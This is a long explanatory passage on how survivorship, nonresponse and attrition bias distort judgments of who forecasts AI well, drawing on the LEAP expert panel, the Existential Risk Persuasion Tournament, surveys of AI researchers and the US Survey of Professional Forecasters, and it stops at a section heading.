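# Survivorship and attrition bias in judging who forecasts AI well

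## How a forecasting record is built and where selection enters

A track record is a forecaster's set of scored forecasts. People use track records to decide whose views on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) deserve weight, but the records are nearly always incomplete. Participants leave panels, skip questions and make predictions that nobody can score for decades. Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by only the members, records or events that remain visible. One cause is attrition, the loss of participants from a panel or tournament.

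In a hypothetical tournament of 100 people, fifty have an average error score of 0.10 and fifty have an average of 0.20, where lower is better, so the group averages 0.15. During the year, 30 people from the weaker half lose interest and leave. The remaining 70 average 0.129. The group's average has improved by about a seventh, although no one forecasts any better than before. A shift of 0.02 is large enough to matter. In October 2025, the same gap separated the language model GPT-4.5 from superforecasters (people with top accuracy in earlier tournaments) on a benchmark that *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites in its synthesis of analyses from the forecasting platform Metaculus.

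### Scoring a forecast

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 100 per cent to a precisely described event, such as an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. An organiser resolves the question by checking what happened against the published criteria and recording a 1 if the event occurred and a 0 if it did not. Nobody can score the forecast until the question is resolved.

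The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Someone who gave 80 per cent to an event that occurred scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event had not occurred, the score would have been (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25 on every question. Some tournaments add up the squared gaps over all possible answers, which doubles these figures for a yes-or-no question, so scores from two tournaments can be compared directly only if both use the same convention.

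Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, uses the statistician A. P. Dawid's definition: of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30 per cent probability, 30 per cent occur in the long run. Calibration alone is not enough to show that a forecaster is useful. Where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a person who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell wet days from dry ones.

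Both measures depend on resolved questions. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* compared collective forecasts with outcomes on about one million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*. The forecasts generally matched the observed rates but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Questions that were still open could not count toward that result.

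### Five filters between forecasters and their records

A score has to pass five filters before it can influence anyone: joining, answering, staying, resolving and being noticed.

Selection first enters at recruitment, because organisers invite only some people and some of those decline. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists selection bias among the limitations of expert surveys for this reason.

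Forecasters who join a tournament then choose which questions to answer. In the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, a bot running on an Anthropic model placed 33rd against 1,130 people, which *AI forecasting in 2026* reports as roughly the top 3 per cent. Only 54 forecasters had answered more than three quarters of the questions. The bot also placed 33rd against those 54, which put it in the top 61 per cent. Everyone ahead of it was therefore in that group, and its top 3 per cent ranking largely reflects the number of entrants who answered fewer questions.

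When a survey is repeated in waves, who stays in it can affect the results. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a repeated survey about AI that the Forecasting Research Institute runs with experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026, the institute repeated a question from the first wave. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) compares the two sets of answers from the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves. Using this group, called a matched panel, prevents a change in who answered from being mistaken for a change in opinion, but the group includes only people who stayed in the survey.

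A forecasting record that counts only resolved questions can be biased because some outcomes resolve a question sooner than others. Lehmann gives the example of 30-year earthquake forecasts for areas of California, which the US Geological Survey published in 2008. Before 2038, a forecast can resolve only if the earthquake happens, so an early tally includes only areas that had one and makes even perfect forecasts look too low.

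The last and least systematic filter is whether a forecast gets noticed. The website AI Forecast Ledger, in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), logs what it calls "the loudest public predictions about AI". By September 2026 it held eleven, of which five had settled and one had come true. This is a fair test of those eleven predictions but poor evidence about AI forecasters in general, because a cautious forecast seldom attracts much attention.

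These losses compound. If each of the five filters passed 80% of the scores that reached it, about a third of the scores would remain.

Nonresponse covers people who were invited to a panel or survey and never took part, while attrition covers people who took part and then left. Survivorship bias is a mistake in reasoning that either kind of loss can lead to. Lehmann gives the classic example of damaged aircraft, where investigators see only the damage that still allowed a plane to return. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) treats attrition as a form of nonresponse, but with a practical difference. According to the report, organisers know a great deal about people who leave after the first wave, including how they answered, but may know little more than a name and an address for people who refused at the outset.

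### How much selection distorts an average

One identity governs the whole subject. Let S be a forecaster's score, and let R equal 1 if the score is in the record and 0 if it is missing. For someone who left, S is the score that this person would have earned by staying. Then

E[S | R = 1] − E[S] = Cov(S, R) / P(R = 1)

The left side is the bias, which is the average score in the record minus the average over everybody. On the right, P(R = 1) is the share of scores in the record, and the covariance Cov(S, R) measures how much the score and presence in the record vary together.

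The product SR equals S for everyone in the record and 0 for everyone else, so its average over the full group is E[SR] = E[S | R = 1] × P(R = 1). By definition, Cov(S, R) = E[SR] − E[S] × E[R], and E[R] is P(R = 1). Substituting the first equation into the second gives Cov(S, R) = P(R = 1) × (E[S | R = 1] − E[S]). Dividing by P(R = 1) gives the result, E[S | R = 1] − E[S] = Cov(S, R) / P(R = 1). In the invented tournament, the covariance is 0.09 − 0.15 × 0.7 = −0.015, and dividing by 0.7 gives the false improvement of −0.021.

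The number of people who drop out is therefore a poor guide to how much the average is distorted. Suppose 80 of the 100 members leave, 40 from each half. The covariance is zero and the remaining 20 still average 0.15. In a different tournament, 90 people score 0.12, and the other ten, who answer every question with complete certainty and are wrong 42 per cent of the time, score 0.42. The average is again 0.15. If only those ten leave, it falls to 0.12, a larger distortion than the loss of 30 people caused in the first example.

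Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, split the same bias into three factors:

bias = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between S and R, f is the share of the population in the record and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. The equation follows from algebra alone, so it holds whatever the reason people are missing. As a baseline, random sampling keeps the size of ρ at around 1/√N in a population of N, which is about 0.1 for 100 people and 0.01 for 10,000. A weak correlation between skill and staying therefore adds little to the sampling noise in a panel of 100, but on a large platform its effect can be much larger than the noise.

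Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. Survey data suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between planning to vote for Donald Trump and reporting it. Because of that small correlation, an estimate based on the answers of 2.3 million people, 1 per cent of eligible voters, had the same mean squared error as one from a random sample of about 400. Collecting more forecasts from the same self-selected crowd would likewise make its average look more certain without making it more representative.

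Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the most and least accurate groups in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 contest among 169 experts and superforecasters, differed by 0.18 standard deviations. The formula gives the correlation between score and staying that could create or hide a gap of that size. If half the members of one group went missing, the middle factor would equal 1, and a correlation of 0.18 would be enough. If a tenth went missing, the correlation would have to be 0.54, which is hard to believe.

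Survey researchers often write the bias as the missing share multiplied by the difference between those present and those missing. For the invented tournament, that is 0.3 × (0.129 − 0.20), or −0.021 again. The National Research Council cites Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva's compilation of 59 studies, which found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the bias. It also describes two surveys, with response rates of 25 and 50 per cent, whose results were statistically indistinguishable in 77 of 84 comparisons.

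An election reveals the true average, so pollsters can work backwards to ρ. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) does this for each state in the 2024 US presidential election. It takes correlations scattered around zero as a sign of negligible bias, and correlations centred elsewhere as a sign of persistent bias. People studying forecasters lack this advantage because no comparable event reveals the scores that departed forecasters would have earned.

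### Three ways for a score to be missing

Analysts' options for dealing with the covariance depend on why scores are missing. X stands for everything the organisers recorded about a participant, such as field, age and earlier scores.

Scores are missing completely at random if their absence has nothing to do with either S or X. This would happen if a mail server discarded every tenth invitation to the next wave. The record would contain fewer scores, but its average would differ from the average of the full set only by chance.

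Statisticians, confusingly, call scores "missing at random" if absence depends only on things the organisers observed. For example, economists might leave an AI panel more often than computer scientists, while good and bad forecasters within each field leave at the same rate. If the two fields differ in accuracy, the raw average of the remaining scores is wrong. But the average within each field is still right, so analysts can correct the overall average by weighting the fields in their original proportions.

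Scores are missing not at random if their absence depends on what the missing scores would have been, even after accounting for the observed data. For example, among economists of the same age with the same earlier scores, those who see their open forecasts going wrong might quit before the questions resolve.

A standard decomposition of the covariance shows where the difference lies:

Cov(S, R) = E[Cov(S, R | X)] + Cov(E[S | X], E[R | X])

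The last term is the part of the association between forecasters' scores and whether they stay that is explained by their recorded characteristics, and reweighting can remove it. The term before it is the association that remains among forecasters with the same recorded characteristics. That term is zero when scores are missing at random and usually nonzero otherwise, but we can't tell which is true from the recorded scores alone.

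The same departures can fall into either class, depending on what the organisers recorded. If the organisers of the invented tournament had recorded at entry which members belonged to the stronger half, they could average each half separately and recover 0.15. Without that record, the loss is not at random and they cannot correct the 0.129. Surveys of volunteering in the United States have had this problem. People who volunteer answer surveys at higher rates than people who do not, and the National Research Council reports that the difference persists within demographic subgroups, so conventional adjustments cannot correct the bias.

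Nonresponse can also bias some of a panel's results much more than others. Lafférs et al. (2026), in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, modelled the link between whether people respond and how they answer in the American National Election Studies. They estimated a correlation of about 0.47 for a question about satisfaction and about 0.14 for another about whether things had got worse. Correcting for nonresponse substantially changed the results for a few attitudes and barely changed them for most. Similarly, if forecasters drop out of an AI panel, its average Brier score could look better than it should even if its median forecast is unaffected.

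### Superforecasters, domain experts and the difficulty of AI

Comparisons of people who forecast AI are usually between superforecasters and domain experts. Superforecasters are people selected for top accuracy in earlier, mostly geopolitical, tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that the psychologist Philip Tetlock and collaborators gave the name to the top 2 per cent in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, and that the company Good Judgment Inc now certifies a small number of others. Domain experts are recruited for their knowledge of the subject, regardless of their forecasting record. Every superforecaster has therefore already joined, answered, stayed, been scored and been noticed elsewhere, while an expert may never have had a forecast scored.

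*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that when recent studies describe AI as "superforecaster-level", they mean the level of a pooled forecast from several skilled people. A pooled forecast is much harder to match than one person's. In the XPT, the median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation.

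Building a forecasting record on AI is hard, partly because few questions have resolved. By the time of its first accuracy report, in 2025, the XPT had outcomes for 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts of AI progress on four of them, covering three language-model benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad. On average, experts had given the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6 per cent and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. The experts did better, but progress exceeded expectations on all four questions, so the results are closer to a single test than to four independent ones.

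Forecasting horizons are also long. In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert expected artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work, in 2050, on the condition that it arrives before 2100. Even questions with nearer dates can stay open long after the event. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median expert probability of 60 per cent that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises the solution, which it does at least two years after publication, so a proof published in November 2026 could not resolve the question before November 2028. The superforecaster Dan Mayland noticed this rule and therefore put the chance for 2027 at 2 per cent. A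 good score on that part of the question would reflect close reading of the terms more than insight into AI.

AI can also advance while a survey is still open. LEAP's eighth wave asked for the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI model would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Participants who answered in the last days could have known this result, but those who answered early could not. Anyone who had left the panel a wave earlier would have made their forecasts when AI was at a different stage.

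Fast change also makes shifts in opinion hard to interpret. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review, reports that the median date for artificial general intelligence in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061, in results published in 2018, to 2047 in a 2023 survey. It leaves open whether researchers were responding to evidence or continuing an old habit of predicting that it was about 15 to 25 years away. A median could also move because different people answered, and surveying the same people repeatedly can rule that out only for those who keep responding.

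## Who joins and who leaves panels on the future of AI

LEAP, which surveys experts about AI every month, gives an unusually detailed picture of who responds. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025, asks five or six questions in each wave, and announced that November that it would continue for another three years. Murphy and colleagues described both the people they invited and the people who answered, so outsiders can check how closely the panel resembles the population it is meant to represent.

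### Recruitment and response

The organisers wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, so they drew up lists in four fields. The computer scientists were highly cited authors and first authors of top-rated papers at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. The economists included leading authors on growth and technology and members of a standing panel of prominent US economists. The industry experts were core contributors to the leading AI models and technical staff at companies that had raised $500 million or more. The policy experts were research staff from 62 think tanks, or AI programmes within them. The lists began with 1,773 names, and the organisers later expanded them to 4,013 to get enough participants.

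Of those 4,013 people, 280 (7 per cent) completed at least one of the first three surveys. The rate was 10.9 per cent for policy staff, 8.5 per cent for both computer scientists and economists, and 3.5 per cent for industry staff. LEAP's headline figure of 339 experts is larger, probably because it also counts people whom invitees recommended. The organisers had asked each person to suggest two colleagues they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, a sensible guard against recruiting only like-minded people.

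Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, about $167 per survey, and can win prizes for accuracy and for well-argued reasoning. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, so the basic fee is about $227 an hour. That is generous for survey research, but it may mean little to an engineer at a leading AI company.

Superforecasters earn half as much per survey as LEAP's experts and spent twice as long on it, yet 60 of the 67 whom the organisers invited through Good Judgment Inc took part. Any comparison of the two groups therefore involves 7 per cent of the expert list and 90 per cent of the superforecaster list. Most of the selection of superforecasters took place in earlier tournaments, so the higher figure does not mean that they went through less of it. Much of the public sample also consists of people who had already stuck with long projects. The organisers first approached about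 2,600 people who had shown commitment in the institute's earlier projects, which ran for several weeks, and the public sample reached about 1,400.

Some groups of experts were much more likely to respond than others. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good, made up 14 per cent of invitees and 28 per cent of respondents. Staff of top AI labs made up 18 per cent of invitees and 8 per cent of respondents. If these shares all describe the same pool of invitations, invitees with ties to the movement were about 2.4 times as likely to respond as those without, and lab employees were about 0.4 times as likely as people who worked elsewhere. Invitees and respondents differed much less in experience and citation counts.

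The organisers counted people as having a tie to the movement if they identified with it, if their employer had received funding from it, or if their work focused on AI safety or catastrophic risk. It is easier to learn how someone identifies if they enrol, so part of the gap may be an artefact of measurement. Probably not all of it is, because people who work on the dangers of AI have an obvious reason to answer questions about its future.

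### What raking can and cannot repair

Murphy and colleagues corrected for the imbalance by raking, which adjusts respondents' weights until the weighted sample matches known totals for the target group. Suppose, for example, that 100 experts answer, and that 30 have ties to Effective Altruism and 10 work at top labs. On the invitation list, those shares are 15 and 20 per cent.

Everyone starts with a weight of 1. The analyst multiplies the weight of each person with ties to the movement by 15/30 and the weight of everyone else by 85/70. The movement's share is now right, but the lab staff's weights add up to 9.3 instead of 20. The analyst therefore multiplies their weights by 20/9.3 and everyone else's by 80/90.7. This corrects the lab share but raises the movement's share from 15 to 15.8. After one more pass through both steps, the two shares are within 0.01 of their targets and the analyst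 can stop.

| Group | People | Total weight after first step | Total weight after second step | Final total weight | Final weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to movement, top lab | 4 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 1.03 |
| Ties to movement, elsewhere | 26 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 0.42 |
| No ties, top lab | 6 | 7.3 | 15.7 | 15.9 | 2.65 |
| No ties, elsewhere | 64 | 77.7 | 68.5 | 69.1 | 1.08 |

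If people with ties to the movement give rapid AI progress a 40 per cent chance and everyone else gives it 20 per cent, the raw average is 26 per cent and the raked average is 23 per cent.

LEAP's version used age, gender, continent, education and years of experience as well as the two affiliations, and gave each of the four fields a quarter of the total weight. "The median expert" therefore refers to an equal mix of the four professions, although industry supplied 36 per cent of the original invitees and policy 16 per cent.

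Raking barely changed the results, even though it doubled the share of people with ties to Effective Altruism. In each of the first three waves, the typical shift in the experts' median forecast was zero, and the middle half of the shifts lay between −0.09 and 0.01 standard deviations of the forecasts. The largest shift on any question was 0.38 standard deviations. Raking can move a median only if the groups it reweights give different answers, and on most LEAP questions their answers apparently did not differ by much. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy staff also gave similar forecasts.

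This is good evidence that the traits on the organisers' list did not distort the medians, but it cannot rule out distortion from anything else. Suppose that everyone who answers in the invented panel gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, whatever their background. Suppose also that lab staff as a whole would have given it 50 per cent, but the ones who expect the fastest progress were too busy to reply. The raw and raked averages are both 20 per cent, while the average for everyone on the list would have been 26 per cent. The estimate is six points too low even though the weights match their targets perfectly. The absent answers are missing not at random, and no weighting of the answers received can recover them.

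*Hybrid Panels* (2026) compares people who said they would probably join a survey panel that combines human and AI participants with people who said they probably would not. Those willing to join averaged 3.63 on a scale of attitudes towards AI, against 3.13 for the others. The two groups did not differ in education, so weighting the panel by education would not have reduced that gap. They did differ in gender and political leaning, but weighting by those traits would have removed only the part of the gap that they explain.

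Forecasting skill is another trait that LEAP's weights leave out. The organisers had measured the accuracy of 832 members of the public in an earlier project. They split this group into a more accurate half and a less accurate half, and compared their answers on 68 forecasts of AI progress. The two groups did not differ significantly on half of the forecasts. The more accurate group expected less progress on 28 per cent and more on 22 per cent. So if the weaker forecasters in this group stopped answering, the panel's predictions would hardly change. Murphy and colleagues report no similar check for the experts, and acknowledge that their weighting variables may not capture all the variation in opinion.

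### Departures between waves

Expert completions fell by 23 per cent from the first wave to the second and by 4 per cent from the second to the third, so the third wave had about 74 per cent as many as the first. Most of this loss came after the first survey, when people had discovered how much work it involved. Policy staff were the most willing to join, but their completions fell fastest between the second and third waves, by 7.2 per cent. The drop was 5.3 per cent for industry staff, 4.7 per cent for computer scientists, 3.5 per cent for superforecasters and 1.7 per cent for economists.

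These are changes in totals, so they are only a rough guide to how many individuals left. A late recruit can offset a departure in the total, and someone who misses one wave may return for the next. The published counts also seem inconsistent. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel's own account of that round, reports 277 experts. A 23 per cent fall to 277 would imply about 360 in the first wave, but only 339 completed at least one of the first three waves, so the two documents must use different counting methods.

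Less information is public about later waves. Two Forecasting Research Institute summaries report the median expert predictions but not the number of completions: *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, on the fourth wave, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, on the tenth, which closed on 7 July 2026. Readers therefore cannot tell how many experts were still responding.

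The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, is a partial exception, because the Forecasting Research Institute reported that 264 people were in its matched panel, meaning they completed both the first and eighth waves. The full panel has 339 experts and 60 superforecasters, so at most 399 people could have completed the first wave, and roughly two thirds or more of those who did also completed the eighth. That is a respectable rate for a survey of this length, though some of them may have skipped waves in between.

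The matched panel forecast twice, nine months apart, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. They used the Technological Richter Scale, on which the writer Nate Silver ranks inventions by their impact. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade", and electricity is at level 8, a "technology of the century". The matched experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Among individuals, 74 per cent stayed within one point of their first answer, 15 per cent rose by more than a point and 11 per cent fell by more than a point. The share of matched experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38 to 53 per cent.

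Turnover cannot have produced this rise, but the people who left might not have moved in the same direction. If a share s of the original group stayed, then

average change for everyone = s × (change among stayers) + (1 − s) × (change among leavers)

If s is two thirds and the leavers' views did not change, the experts' rise of 0.20 becomes a rise of 0.13 for the whole group. To cancel the rise, the leavers' average would have had to fall by 0.40, twice as far as the stayers' average rose. That seems unlikely in a year when AI improved quickly, so the direction of the change is probably right for the original group too. Its size is less certain, because people who find AI increasingly important have more reason to keep answering monthly surveys about it than people who have come to see it as hype.

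The institute could compare the first-wave answers of panelists who stayed with those of panelists who left. A difference would show that the panel had lost a particular kind of opinion. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that it hadn't, because two people who gave the same answer in 2025 may have disagreed by 2026.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT required more of its participants than LEAP does. From June to October 2022 they made forecasts alone, defended them in teams, tried to persuade one another and helped to write up each team's arguments. The clearest figures on who finished come from a post by Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute on the tournament's questions about biological risk. At the start, 89 superforecasters and 14 experts on biological risk completed a survey about catastrophes caused by pathogens. At the end, 73 of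 the superforecasters and seven of the experts completed it again, a drop of 18 per cent among superforecasters and half among experts.

Attrition on that scale can invalidate a comparison between the groups. The experts' closing estimate of the chance that pathogens would cause human extinction by 2100 was 1.01 per cent, against 0.012 per cent for the superforecasters. The expert figure is the median of only seven answers, which is the fourth in order. If the seven missing answers had all been higher than those received, or all lower, the median for the original 14 would have fallen outside the range of the answers received.

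Williams and the institute checked whether dropout explained the changes they had listed between the opening and closing surveys, and it did not, since the same changes appeared among participants who completed both. As with LEAP's matched panel, though, the experts who dropped out might not have revised their forecasts in the same way, and with only seven left, one unusual person can have a large effect.

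Recruitment had already narrowed the field. The institute found its experts through advertising, organisations that work on existential risk, university departments and laboratories. One channel was a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Eight of the 14 biological-risk experts were graduate students. When a reader asked whether such recruits might be more worried than most specialists, the institute replied that it expected them to be more concerned than people at, for example, a global health security conference. It added that it was unclear what a representative list of such experts would look like. Without a list, nobody can calculate the share who declined or choose the population totals needed for raking. LEAP's organisers had a list, so they could calculate their response rate, which was a low 7 per cent.

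Some participants also stopped trying without formally leaving. The evidence is anecdotal and comes from comments that a handful of people posted online afterwards. One remembered that only about a third of their group took part in the discussion. Another felt that discussion had reached sharply diminishing returns a couple of weeks into a persuasion phase that lasted almost three months. Others recalled careless answers, such as giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050. One participant had a better experience and thought that most of the best discussions came late. People who write about a tournament are themselves a selected group, so these accounts are not a reliable guide to how common the problem was.

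Completion counts miss one kind of attrition, because someone who clicks through the final survey counts as having stayed, however little thought went into the answers. LEAP's organisers look for such people and exclude anyone who averages both less than 15 minutes a survey and fewer than ten words of explanation per question. Over the first three waves, this removed two experts and 35 members of the public. Excluding them improves the remaining data but adds another small difference between the people who joined and the people in the results.

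### Response rates in surveys of AI researchers

Most of what people cite as expert opinion on AI comes from larger surveys that contact each researcher once. The research group AI Impacts ran one in 2022 among people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the group's next survey, run in 2023, which covered six publication venues instead of two. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a May 2024 survey on whether AI could have experiences of its own. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the group's methods, Katja Grace compares the 2023 survey with one by O'Donovan and colleagues that had about 4,250 respondents, 53 per cent more.

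| Survey | People approached | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2022 | About 4,271 authors from two conferences | 738 | 17% |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2023 | About 20,000 authors from six venues | 2,778 | About 15% |
| Murphy and colleagues (LEAP), 2025 | 4,013 experts in four fields | 280 | 7% |
| *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2024 | Conference authors from 2022 | 582 | 6.2% |
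| O'Donovan and colleagues | Over 100,000, judging by the response rate | About 4,250 | 4% |

The survey with the most respondents has the lowest response rate, but neither number is enough to determine how representative a survey is. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* has an advantage that its response rate does not measure. Its invitation did not name the specific topic, so researchers were unlikely to decline out of impatience with talk of conscious machines.

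People who are more involved in a subject are much more likely to answer a survey about it. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) describes a survey about reviewing practices that the ICLR 2025 conference emailed to its participants. About 6 per cent of authors responded, along with 11.2 per cent of reviewers, 38.6 per cent of area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, and 88.7 per cent of the senior area chairs above them. A survey on the dangers of AI could easily show the same pattern, with safety researchers the most likely to respond. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, includes a warning about this from its author. More than a fifth of its respondents also dropped out partway through, leaving 87 for the final third of the questionnaire.

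Selection can also run in the other direction. Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013 is one of the few to have followed up with people who did not reply. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, who called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". The worry was that other sceptics had ignored it too, which would make human-level AI look closer than experts really believed. Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and wrote to them personally, pressing them to answer, and three did. Two of them expected human-level AI earlier than both the average and the median of their group, and the third's estimate fell between the average and the median. These answers don't support the worry, but they hardly settle the matter, because the other 25 had now declined twice and someone with Dreyfus's view of the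 questionnaire would surely have been among them.

Lab staff are scarce in other expert samples too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 participants. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. The results give the type of employer for 227 participants, nine of whom worked for a frontier AI company.

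Two samples of experts can differ widely in their views of AI. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 33 per cent of AI practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 56 per cent of the experts in a Pew Research Center survey. Differences in who took part may not explain the whole gap, because the two surveys' samples of the general public differed by almost the same proportion, with 10 per cent favourable in the newer survey and 17 per cent in Pew's. Different wording or a change in mood between the surveys could have lowered the newer survey's figures for both groups.

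### Researchers who have dropped off the list

All these response rates cover only people who were invited. A list of recent conference authors leaves out anyone who used to publish there and no longer does, and in machine learning the list has changed a great deal. Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed the careers of more than 5,000 scientists who were active at leading machine-learning venues in the decade before 2012. In December 2012 a neural network called AlexNet achieved a breakthrough in image recognition. Deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, then began to displace the statistical methods on which many of these scientists had built their reputations, a change that most of the field had not expected.

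Bao and colleagues found that the leading venues moved quickly towards deep learning, while previously successful researchers and members of established teams adapted more slowly. Those who kept to their old topics published more papers, but after 2012 their work had less impact. Bao and colleagues studied research careers and collected no forecasts, so applying their findings to surveys is an inference, though a fairly direct one, because survey organisers find AI researchers through recent papers at these same venues, which had come to favour researchers who switched to deep learning.

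LEAP's method for listing top-cited computer scientists creates this tilt. The organisers counted only papers from 2012 onwards, dropped those with fewer than 30 citations and ranked authors by citations to the remaining papers. A researcher who published their best work in 2005 and has doubted neural networks ever since has little chance of appearing. This is reasonable for LEAP's stated purpose, since policymakers consult people who are prominent now.

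Turnover becomes a problem when someone compares surveys from different years and treats a change in the median as experts changing their minds. Authors at NeurIPS in 2010 and in 2022 are largely different people, and many in the later group entered the field because they expected deep learning to succeed. That alone could have moved the median towards earlier dates for advanced AI. Raking cannot correct for this, because its targets come from the same list of authors. To find out how much of the change is due to turnover, researchers would have to track down the people in an old conference programme, including those who now work on something else.

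## Whether the forecasters who leave are less accurate

Losing members changes a panel's average accuracy only if leaving is related to accuracy. Testing this requires many departures and many known outcomes, and panels on AI are too new to have both. The best evidence comes from economics, where some surveys of forecasters have run for decades and new figures for growth and inflation arrive every quarter.

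### The US Survey of Professional Forecasters

The US Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected predictions about the American economy every quarter since late 1968. About 40 people have answered each round since the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990 (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022, *Surveys of Professionals*). Respondents give single figures, called point forecasts, and for some variables they also fill in a histogram, assigning a probability to each of several ranges, such as inflation of 2 to 3 per cent. They answer anonymously, but each has an identification number, so researchers can follow one person's forecasts over time. When someone changes employer, however, the number sometimes stays with the firm, so one long record can belong to two people.

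Few respondents stay for long. Bürgi (2023), in *How to Deal With Missing Observations in Surveys of Professional Forecasters*, counts almost 450 contributors over the survey's first 210 quarters, with an average of 19 forecasts each, equivalent to less than five years of responding every quarter.

*Do survey joiners and leavers differ from regular participants?* (Clements, 2021) used the 96 surveys from 1991 to 2014 to compare newcomers and leavers with everyone else. A leaver was someone who answered none of the next eight surveys, so skipping a year did not count as leaving. On average, 39 people answered each survey, of whom 1.4 were new and 1.4 were answering for the last time, which makes about 130 departures in all.

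Some quarters are harder to forecast than others, and a person who left during a recession could look worse than one who left in a calm year. Clements dealt with this by comparing people only with others who answered the same survey:

s_it = α_t + β d_it + u_it

s_it is person i's error in survey t, and α_t is a separate constant for each survey that accounts for how hard that quarter was to predict. The variable d_it equals 1 if this was the person's last survey and 0 otherwise, and u_it is the residual. The coefficient β is the average extra error of people who are about to leave. For point forecasts, the error is the squared gap between forecast and outcome. For histograms, Clements used the ranked probability score, which resembles the Brier score but penalises probability more heavily the further it lies from the outcome.

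The table gives β for each type of forecast, first from this equation and then from a version that adds a separate constant for each person (an individual fixed effect).

| Forecast | Error of other members | Leavers' extra error | Extra error with individual fixed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth this quarter, point | 0.169 | 0.088 (significant) | 0.063 (significant) |
| GDP growth four quarters ahead, point | 0.320 | 0.058 (borderline) | 0.048 (not significant) |
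| Inflation this quarter, point | 0.093 | 0.016 (not significant) | −0.004 (not significant) |
| Inflation four quarters ahead, point | 0.110 | −0.008 (not significant) | −0.007 (not significant) |
| GDP growth, histogram | 0.309 | 0.116 in third-quarter surveys (significant), no clear gap in others | 0.102 in third-quarter surveys (borderline), no clear gap in others |
| Inflation, histogram | 0.219 | 0.073 to 0.166 in three of the four quarters (significant) | −0.008 to 0.068 (not significant) |

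Leavers were clearly worse at predicting GDP growth in the current quarter. Their squared error was about 50% larger, which corresponds to a typical miss of 0.51 percentage points instead of 0.41. Their point forecasts of inflation were as accurate as other forecasters'. Their histogram forecasts were worse for inflation in most quarters, but worse for GDP growth in only one.

The result is patchy, so some of the gaps may be due to luck. Clements made 12 comparisons for leavers, counting each quarter's histograms separately, and five were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. The comparisons are not independent, because the same people made all the forecasts, but at least one of the differences is probably real.

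Newcomers' first point forecasts were no less accurate than those of established members. Their inflation histograms were less accurate, especially when Clements allowed the disadvantage to fade over several surveys instead of vanishing after one. Newcomers were also less certain. In first-quarter surveys, their histograms for GDP growth had about twice the variance of other members'.

### What individual fixed effects change

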